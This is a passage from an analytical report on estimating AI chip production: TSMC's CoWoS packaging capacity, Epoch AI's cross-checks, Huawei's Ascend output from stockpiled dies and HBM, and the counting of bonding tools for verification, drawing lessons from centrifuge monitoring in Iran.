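Revenue shows when a company sold a chip, which is some time after TSMC packaged it. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so it assigns two thirds of the packaging to the quarter before the sale and one third to the quarter of the sale. For example, it estimates 335,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next. Packaging in the last quarter of 2025 is a third of the first figure plus two thirds of the second, or about 372,000 chips, which is 11 percent more than the quarter's sales figure.

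In an earlier estimate for 2025, Epoch AI shifted supply back by eight weeks instead of shifting demand. Because capacity was growing, this reduced the year's supply to between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers. The four designers' estimated share was over 90 percent, compared with about 87 percent in the later accounts, which also changed some assumptions about unfinished chips.

Some chips wait much longer than eight weeks. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the US government allowed the exports. The H200 is an H100 with more memory. At about 30 chips per wafer, this stock would have used some 24,000 wafers, nearly 4 percent of the year's supply, without appearing in sales. Epoch AI guesses, based on when Nvidia was switching its production to Blackwell, that the chips were completed over the four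 quarters of 2025, with 45 percent in the third.

When Nvidia sells these chips, the error reverses, because sales then include chips that TSMC packaged in an earlier year. The think tank IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that a new US rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Existing stock could have supplied 700,000 of them without using any new packaging capacity. But Reuters reported in *Nvidia Sees $1 Trillion Chip Sales in 2027* (2026) that Nvidia was also restarting H200 production, so later H200 sales could come from stock or new production.

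Company accounts report unsold stock in dollars at production cost. Epoch AI divides that value by an estimated cost per chip to estimate the number of chips. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, and the 700,000 H200s, at $3,480 each, account for about $2.4 billion. AMD's stock is harder to convert because its accounts do not separate accelerators from other products, so Epoch AI assumes that accelerators make up between 15 and 70 percent of it. Epoch AI does not model stock for Google and Amazon, whose manufacturing partners hold the finished chips, so it probably underestimates what those two companies used.

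Stock can also build up before packaging. In 2023, Nvidia ordered many more H100 logic wafers than TSMC could package, and TSMC stored them almost finished, according to Patel and colleagues. Like Iran's partly enriched uranium, these wafers had already been through much of the process, so once TSMC added packaging capacity, it could turn them into accelerators without waiting for a fab to make more.

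### Comparing demand with supply

If both sides of the estimate are right, demand for packaging cannot exceed supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used these shares of CoWoS supply:

| Quarter | Share of supply |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% |

The high shares come from a time when packaging was scarce, and the drop follows TSMC's expansion. This pattern is a useful check because the demand estimate relies mainly on revenue and the supply estimate on reported capacity. But the two highest shares depend on when Nvidia made its H20s, weaker chips designed for China. The United States restricted their export in April 2025, leaving Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 that it could not sell. Those chips would have used about 22,000 wafers, nearly a tenth of supply over the two quarters. Epoch AI had to assume when Nvidia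 built them. If Nvidia built them earlier than assumed, the two shares would fall towards 90 percent.

Comparing estimated use with supply can miss large errors when supply is larger. About 13 percent of 2025 supply, or 84,000 wafers, is not accounted for by the four designers' estimated use. That is enough for almost 1.3 million B200s. Epoch AI attributes this remainder to some mix of other customers, idle capacity and errors in its own estimates.

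Epoch AI corrected one such error in March 2026, when it cut its estimate of Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. It had inferred the first figure from Amazon's data centres and replaced it after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The extra 1.1 million chips would have used about 44,000 wafers, based on the number of wafers left for Amazon after subtracting those of the other three designers. Even if TSMC had packaged them all in 2025, they would have fitted within that year's unexplained remainder.

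### Other checks, and how independent they are

Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Epoch AI divided this by its estimated cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, the same range that outside reports gave. The match supports the cost estimate but is a weak test of the packaging estimate. Packaging costs $12,000 per wafer, and each wafer yields about 30 chips, so packaging accounts for only about $400 of a chip's cost of about $2,900. If the true number of packages per wafer were a fifth lower, the cost per chip would rise by about 3 percent, which is too small to detect in a range that wide.

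A comparison with SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tests the estimate of logic wafers instead. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre process by $20,000 a wafer. For the four quarters of 2025, this gives 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent more wafers than SemiAnalysis estimated. Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter, so its assumed price may be too low. SemiAnalysis's counts imply prices of about $20,800 to $22,700 a wafer.

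Other analysts have estimated how many CoWoS wafers each company used:

| Company and year | Epoch AI | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan), 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |

JP Morgan's figures for Google cover Broadcom, which has Google's chips made, and may include chips for other customers. The remaining estimates agree to within a tenth. But Epoch AI also compares its market shares with estimates from SemiWiki, an industry website that supplied much of the capacity data behind those shares. JP Morgan has not published its method, so it is unclear whether it used the same supplier reports. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when they share sources. The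 average of six expert opinions on the IR-1 has the same weakness, because two of them came from one television interview.

Epoch AI's error ranges can understate the uncertainty. Epoch runs thousands of simulations, drawing each uncertain number independently, so a high value for one can offset a low value for another. If several numbers came from analysts who made the same mistake, the errors would add up instead.

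Company disclosures provide a stronger test. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The combined total is only 2 percent too low, but the errors do not cancel in packaging demand because a Blackwell uses about twice as much of a wafer as a Hopper. The missing Blackwells would have used about 30,000 wafers and the extra Hoppers about 10,000, so the model underestimated packaging demand by about 20,000 wafers over the whole period.

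Huang's figures can be used to check the estimated number of chips, but not the packages per wafer or TSMC's capacity. At Natanz, inspectors eventually weighed the enriched uranium, which settled the dispute over output. TSMC has not published a comparable figure for packaged wafers.

### Capacity in 2026

As of late November 2026, the coverage in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still ended with the last quarter of 2025. Its forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 already looks low. In March, the research firm IDC reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 (Zeng, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, 2026). In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000.

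TSMC appears to have raised its target for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed a July report in which equipment makers said that TSMC had originally planned for 110,000 wafers a month and would now exceed 130,000. The newest figure, from September, is also 130,000, with 260,000 planned by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026).

If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over 2026, the year's supply is 1.2 million wafers, 18 percent more than the 1.02 million in the table above. The extra 180,000 wafers would be enough for about 2.7 million chips the size of a B200.

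The four later reports are probably closer to the truth, but they aren't separate measurements. Three came through other publications, from investors, equipment makers or unnamed sources. The reports also describe TSMC's planned packaging capacity, so they are closer to a nominal rating than an observed rate. Plans for 2027 are even less settled. In July the trade press expected at least 200,000 wafers a month, but TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, who need at least seven to nine months to deliver (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026).

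Some packaging takes place outside TSMC. TrendForce relayed an estimate that other packaging companies would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already used one of them, Amkor, to package H200s for China. An estimate based only on TSMC's capacity would leave out those chips.

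TSMC also packages products that are not accelerators. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because of demand for ordinary processors, which AI agents also need (Yang, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, 2026). An analyst who assumed that all of AMD's wafers were for accelerators would then overestimate its accelerator production.

Packaging capacity predicts output only when packaging is the limiting step. In the last quarter of 2025 the four designers used an estimated 97 percent of the world's HBM but 84 percent of CoWoS supply, so memory was probably the tighter limit. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought that logic wafers had become the main constraint and that the packaging shortage was easing. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its logic wafers could fill.

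Yet TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), it was still short in September, as was capacity for TSMC's most advanced logic chips. If logic wafers were the tighter limit, the extra 180,000 packaging wafers a year would produce far fewer than 2.7 million more accelerators.

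## Estimating China's AI chip output when parts are stockpiled

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend AI accelerators that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Huawei shipped about 812,000, according to IDC data cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

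Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its output is harder for outside analysts to estimate than Nvidia's. It has reason to disclose little, since it obtained many of its parts by evading US export controls, according to Epoch AI. It also built up large stocks of those parts, so for a time it could produce more accelerators than Chinese factories could have made from scratch.

### Estimates for 2025

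Company sources told Bloomberg that Huawei would make 200,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, for sale in 2025 and another 100,000 for its own cloud business (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The sources also expected up to 1 million logic dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends.

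| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 | Ascends that Huawei could make |
| Company sources, in Gulf News | 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Company sources, in Gulf News | Up to 1 million | Logic dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Accelerators shipped, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Accelerators produced |
| IDC, in The Decoder | 812,000 | Accelerators shipped in China |

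Bloomberg's sources were closer to the later estimates than they appear, because the 300,000 figure covers only 910Cs. A 910C contains two logic dies and the older 910B contains one. Making 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies and leave up to 400,000 for 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 accelerators before any packaging losses.

The last three figures agree to within 2 percent. Epoch AI's figure may not be independent, because its model uses SemiAnalysis data elsewhere. IDC's figure covers the completed year and is the best check on the others. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption and called it double the highest public estimates, but it turned out to be about right.

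Such estimates can influence policy. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China drew partly on estimates of Ascend production capacity.

### Logic dies from TSMC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, struggled at first to make Ascend dies in volume. Huawei instead got them from TSMC through an intermediary until the arrangement came to light. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that Huawei received more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million.

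Estimating accelerator output from a die count requires assumptions about the product mix and packaging losses. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* explains the CSIS calculation that 2 million dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, of which about 75 percent survive packaging. TrendForce relayed the 75 percent as the share of 910Cs that had completed packaging, which suggests that the rest were delayed rather than lost. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* converted 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million accelerators. If Huawei had used all the dies in 910Cs, it would have had 1.45 million, or about 1.1 million after losing a quarter in packaging.

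The shipments that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025 contain 1.46 million dies. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would have needed about 1.8 million, equal to nearly two thirds of the TSMC stock by their count and about nine tenths by CSIS's. An estimate based only on Chinese fabs would have left out this stock, which may partly explain Kessler's low figure. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", which could mean new production rather than what Huawei could assemble from parts it already had.

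Production at SMIC is also slow to show up in shipments. JP Morgan estimated that going from a blank wafer to a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with around three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, wafers that SMIC started in May 2025 would have become accelerators around January 2026.

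### How many accelerators the stored memory could supply

The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Chinese companies used the interval to stock up. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that they bought 7 million Samsung "HBM chips", worth more than $1 billion.

"Chip" could mean a single memory die or a stack of them. Patel and colleagues count the same 7 million as stacks, and the price supports that reading. Epoch AI describes the stored stacks as eight dies high and 16 GB each, and uses a price of $15 per GB for smuggled HBM. At that price, 7 million stacks would cost about $1.7 billion, while 7 million single dies would cost $210 million.

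Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks:

| Stock | Stacks | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs at 80% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung deliveries in the last month | 7 million | 875,000 | 700,000 |
| All foreign HBM | 13 million | 1,625,000 | 1,300,000 |

The often-quoted figure of 1.6 million 910Cs assumes that none fail in packaging and that Huawei gets all the memory. A 910B needs only four memory stacks, so the same stock would supply twice as many 910Bs.

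Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory remained at the start of 2026. It assumed that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Since late 2024, Huawei had produced about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

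This remainder is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, compared with 410,000 if it received 90 percent. As with Iran's enriched uranium, the size of the stock matters as much as the capacity of the plants and is harder for outsiders to observe.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. After the controls took effect, some firms reportedly attached Samsung HBM to very simple chips that complied with the rules, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. Epoch AI estimated how much memory was smuggled this way from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It concluded that the memory smuggled in 2025 had saved Huawei enough of its own stock to make another 150,000 910Cs, but called the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative".

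The result depends heavily on the assumed price of $15 per GB. Grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to a claim relayed by TrendForce. If the distributors had charged $45 per GB, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for only 50,000 910Cs. However, they may have charged less than the final buyers paid, with middlemen taking the difference.

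### Estimates for 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall once the foreign memory ran out. They thought that CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, because it includes other sources of memory:

| Model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
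|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stored foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The first row comes from Huawei's reported plans. Two insiders said the company intended to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026 (RTHK, 2026). The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited by Epoch AI, that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

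Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is close to Patel and colleagues' range, but the two estimates imply different amounts of memory. Epoch AI assumes that each 950DT has four stacks, so its finished chips contain about 1 million stacks, half the number Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. Some of the difference comes from packaging losses and from the quarter of CXMT's HBM that Epoch AI assigns to other chip designers.

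AI Frontiers is more optimistic about Chinese memory, forecasting about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026. It says this is enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, at a 70 percent yield. That arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks. Single dies, assembled into stacks of eight, would supply about 77,000 accelerators.

Other estimates use different units. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an IFP forecast in units of Nvidia's B300. CFR's figure is another deliberately high assumption.

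| Source | Figure for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could supply |
| AI Frontiers | 600,000 | Accelerators that Chinese HBM could supply, for all designers |
| Company sources, in Gulf News | Up to 1.6 million | Logic dies |
| Insiders, in RTHK | 750,000 | 950PRs only |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Accelerators produced |
| CFR | 2 million | Accelerators, assumed |
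| IFP, in Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 | B300-equivalents |

The 910C and both versions of the 950 use two logic dies each, so the 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 accelerators, not 1.5 million. The die count is also easy to confuse with the 1.6 million 910Cs that the foreign HBM could supply. The news site Forkast wrote that a ceiling of "1.6 million dies" came from the 13 million HBM stacks.

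IFP's range looks far lower than the others because it is expressed in B300s, which are much more powerful than Ascends. Epoch AI estimates that one B300 is as powerful as 6.75 Ascend 950s. If IFP compared the chips in the same way, its range would be 420,000 to 1.08 million 950s.

Timing makes a large difference when memory production is growing this quickly. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, so only wafers started by July could become accelerators in 2026. If the monthly figure rose steadily, CXMT would start about 86,000 wafers between January and July, compared with the 360,000 obtained by multiplying the end-of-2026 rate by twelve. According to Epoch AI, its two timing adjustments together cut Huawei's estimated output from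 Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Even the reduced estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

There is also some doubt about what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei describes it as a proprietary type of HBM, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones and laptops, because it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for HBM. The amount of memory required supports Epoch AI's view, since 750,000 950PRs at 128 GB each need 96 million GB, about four times the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT.

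### Packaging firms and their machines

China has a large packaging industry, but the public evidence about its capacity for AI accelerators consists mostly of investments and equipment orders. *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) reports a $1.1 billion expansion by JCET, one of the country's biggest packaging companies. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026), published in September, describes a broader move into advanced packaging that includes specialist packaging houses and start-ups. Converting the amount invested or the number of firms into packages per month requires knowing which machines the firms bought.

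Past output gives a minimum for packaging capacity. If Chinese plants packaged all 812,000 Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2025 and 80 percent passed, the plants must have processed about 1 million chips. They could have had capacity for many more if they were waiting for parts.

Some of the same companies also help make HBM. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to form the vertical connections in CXMT's memory wafers and stack the dies. The big foreign HBM makers do this work themselves. An analyst who counted bonders only at CXMT could therefore miss some of China's HBM capacity.

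The clearest public figures come from Besi, a Dutch company and the leading supplier of machines that place dies by hybrid bonding. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. EV Group, an important supplier of machines for bonding whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts.

Chinese equipment makers are entering the market too. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the main domestic supplier of machines that polish surfaces before bonding. In October, *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the country's largest chip equipment makers were buying their way into the technology. As Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, export data and foreign companies' accounts will cover a smaller share of the machines in use.

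Hybrid bonder purchases are a poor guide to Ascend production. Huawei plans to use the machines to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, but it is starting with phone chips in 2026 and does not plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory. An analyst who added up China's purchases of hybrid bonders in 2026 would mostly be counting machines for other products or for research.

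### What the export controls cover

The December 2024 controls on HBM and packaging equipment apply to all of China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The United States also added 140 Chinese entities to its list of restricted buyers, but not CXMT. Epoch AI's survey of hybrid bonding and stacking tools shows that the controls do not cover many packaging machines. The table adds the thermal compression bonders that Patel and colleagues describe.

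| Step | Suppliers include | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical channels | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling the channels with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Thermal compression bonding for HBM3 | Hanmi | Yes |
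| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Patel and colleagues doubt that the restriction on Hanmi's newer bonders matters much, because CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. They consider the equipment for the vertical channels more important and say CXMT can still buy it from Japanese suppliers.

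CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be added to the list of restricted buyers. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Records of those purchases would overstate its current capacity if some of the machines are still in storage.

### Which input limited output

Patel and colleagues thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited Huawei's Ascend production in 2025. They estimated that Huawei had enough logic dies for 1.175 million Ascends but enough HBM for only 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei started 2026 with enough HBM left for 430,000 more 910Cs. If that is right, Huawei had enough memory to use up the remaining logic dies, which casts doubt on the view that memory was the limit.

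Huawei might have been saving memory for 2026, or its dies might still have been in its long production line. Packaging could also have been the limit, since Bloomberg's sources partly blamed a persistent shortage on the difficulty of joining two dies in a 910C. They also complained of low production yields, so good logic dies may have been scarcer than Patel and colleagues believed. We cannot tell which of these mattered most without a figure for packaging capacity.

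The evidence of an HBM shortage is stronger for 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that the quoted price of the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), as memory costs rose sharply. Huawei also designed the 950PR to work with more readily available memory. When Beijing sought relief from US export controls in trade talks in 2025, it asked for HBM rather than access to TSMC or lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

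An HBM shortage does not explain what limited supply of the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's 2026 total. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. A shortage of logic dies is one possible cause. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need at least 2.14 million dies, a third more than the 1.6 million that Bloomberg's sources expected. But Patel and colleagues thought there would be enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if Huawei could get the memory. Packaging is another possible cause, since Li's June article described the bottleneck as moving there.

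Even an accurate count of China's bonders would therefore have been a poor guide to Ascend output in 2026. Doubling packaging capacity would not have let the plants make more 950DTs without more HBM, and might have let them make more 950PRs only if SMIC had spare dies.

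## Applying the centrifuge lessons to a count of packaging tools

Memory may not always limit chip output more tightly than packaging does, and a treaty that capped chip production would need an estimate of how much a packaging plant can produce. The table lists each term of the centrifuge estimate and shows whether Iran's experience applies to packaging.

| Factor | Centrifuges in Iran | Packaging tools | Does the precedent carry over? |
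|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Inspectors counted them at declared plants but lost track of new production in 2021 | A few toolmakers hold the sales records, and the public sees some of them | Weakens: the count could be better than Iran's |
| Rate per machine | The IR-1 averaged 22 to 43% of the rate Iran had implied | Maximum rates run from 500 to 10,000 placements an hour, depending on the type of bonder | Holds as a warning, fails as a number |
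| Share running | Machines broke, stood idle or lacked gas | Machines also work on other products | Holds, with an added cause |
| Way of running | Number of passes, tails, piping | Package design, bonding process, place in the line | Holds |
| Inputs in stock | Enriched uranium | HBM stacks and logic dies | Holds |
| Hidden sites | Inspectors can look for traces of uranium | Bonders need little space and leave no such trace | Weakens: hidden plants are harder to detect |
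| Independent check | Inspectors measured what went into Natanz and what came out | No inspection agency publishes output data | Fails |

### What toolmakers' records show

Iran built its own centrifuges, so inspectors had to keep track of rotor tubes and the machines that shaped them. Packaging plants mostly buy their bonders, and from only a few companies. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) puts Hanmi's share of the bonders for HBM3E, the memory in Nvidia's B300, at 90 percent. An inspector with access to the order books of Hanmi, ASMPT, Besi and a few others could list most of the world's thermal compression bonders by model, buyer and delivery date. The IAEA had a comparable list for Iran only while the inventory of centrifuge parts under the 2015 deal was up to date. The list of bonders would still leave out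 machines that Chinese toolmakers sell at home, and it would not show which machines owners had resold or scrapped.

Analysts without that access see only some of the orders. Companies on South Korea's main stock exchange must disclose any single contract worth at least 5 percent of their annual revenue, so Hanmi had to report an order from SK hynix in June 2026. *한미반도체, 442억 SK하이닉스 HBM4 본딩 장비 수주* (권, 2026) puts the order at 44.2 billion won, or 7.66 percent of the previous year's revenue. The filing named the buyer and the equipment model.

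Three months later Hanmi began supplying bonders to a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The buyer and the value are confidential, according to *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026). The order reportedly covers at least ten machines and is probably worth just under the disclosure threshold of about 28.8 billion won.

Even a disclosed order may give only its value, which leaves analysts to guess the price of a machine. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) relays an estimate of about 15 machines, based on a price of roughly 3 billion won each. In an earlier report, TrendForce gave the price of ASMPT's bonders for SK hynix as 4 billion won. MarketPublishers, which sells market reports, puts the average price in 2024 at $1.2 million, or about 1.7 billion won. These prices give very different counts for the same order:

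| Assumed price per machine | Machines in the 44.2 billion won order |
|---|---|
| 4 billion won | 11 |
| 3 billion won | 15 |
| 1.7 billion won | 26 |

ASMPT's machines have two bonding heads each, so one analyst could count the seven machines that SK hynix ordered in 2025 as seven units, and another could count them as fourteen. Applying a per-machine output rate to the count of fourteen would double the estimated output.

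Published sales totals are hard to reconcile too. MarketPublishers counts 152 bonders sold for HBM worldwide in 2024. But TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix* (2024) reports that Samsung's subsidiary SEMES alone delivered nearly 100 in the year to June 2024, when Hanmi had 65 percent of the market. If that share refers to machines sold in the same period, and SEMES made all the rest, the total would be about 280. The two sources may use different periods and definitions, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

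Toolmakers' factories also limit how fast the world's stock of bonders can grow, as Iran's workshops did for centrifuges. TrendForce reported that Hanmi planned to raise the annual capacity of its sixth factory from 264 thermal compression bonders to 420. The company now expects an equipment shortage from 2027 and plans an eighth factory, according to *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응* (박, 2026). During a shortage, orders would run further ahead of deliveries, so an analyst who counted orders as installed machines would overestimate the stock by more.

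Public information also depends on what the companies want to disclose. In July 2026, ASMPT announced orders for more than 50 bonders from packaging contractors, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026). By contrast, *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) describes a gag order across the supply chain for TSMC's next packaging process.

Sales records matter even more because bonders are easy to hide. One of Besi's models measures 1.6 by 1.2 metres, so ten occupy about 19 square metres, less than an eighth of the space a cascade of 164 centrifuges needs at the spacing used in Natanz. The clean room and the rest of the line take up far more space, but environmental sampling would not detect them the way it detects uranium.

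### How much one bonder can do

Besi sells three kinds of bonder that take up the same floor space but differ tenfold in speed, according to its product pages for the *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO advanced* and *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advanced*.

| Model | Type | Maximum placements an hour | Largest die |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC advanced | Thermal compression | 1,000 | 16 mm |
| CHAMEO advanced | Several chips on a wafer or panel | 7,000 | 30 mm, or 40 mm as an option |
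| FC QUANTUM advanced | Flip chip | 10,000 | 20 mm |

An analyst working from photographs could easily confuse them. The fast machines only set the dies down and leave the heating to an oven.

Patel wrote in *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (January 2022) that TSMC had not followed Intel in using thermal compression for logic packaging. A count of thermal compression bonders would therefore have missed TSMC, the largest packager of AI accelerators.

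The number of placements per accelerator also depends on which step a bonder performs. For Huawei's 910C, mounting the finished module on its substrate takes one placement. Placing two logic dies and eight HBM stacks on the interposer takes ten, and building those stacks takes 64 if each contains eight memory dies. ASMPT's 50 machines are for mounting dies on substrates, so an analyst who assumed they were stacking memory would badly misjudge how many accelerators they could help produce.

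Memory designs add more variation. Eitan, of ASMPT, notes in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* that the standard for HBM4, the newest generation, allows from 4 to 16 dies in a stack. Eitan also lists lower throughput as a drawback of bonding with a film between the dies, but ServeTheHome's account of SK hynix's methods credits the same process with high productivity. An analyst who knows which process a plant uses may therefore still not know whether to adjust the rate up or down.

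The closest parallel to the IR-1's nominal and observed rates comes from the toolmaker Kulicke & Soffa. Its presentation *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016) lists a "sprint" rate of 3,000 placements an hour for a thermal compression bonder, due to rise to 3,500 by the end of that year. When the machine had to dip each die in flux, a liquid that cleans the metal before soldering, the rate was about 1,000. Each placement took 6.9 seconds, or about 520 an hour for one head, so the 1,000 figure makes sense only if it counts both heads.

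Most of the difference comes from temperature. In one example, heating and cooling the bonding head took 71 percent of the cycle, and moving and aligning the die took the rest. Operators could speed up the machine by letting the head cool less between dies. Picking up dies at 150°C instead of 80°C raised the rate from 1,236 to 1,726 an hour, a gain of 40 percent with the same equipment. A plant's rate can therefore jump when its engineers change the process, as it did at Natanz when Iran fed its cascades more gas.

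These are a manufacturer's demonstrations, and they leave out breakdowns, changeovers and shortages of parts. No public source appears to give the average rate of bonders in a working plant, though analysts eventually had the equivalent figure for the IR-1 centrifuge.

### New processes and new shapes

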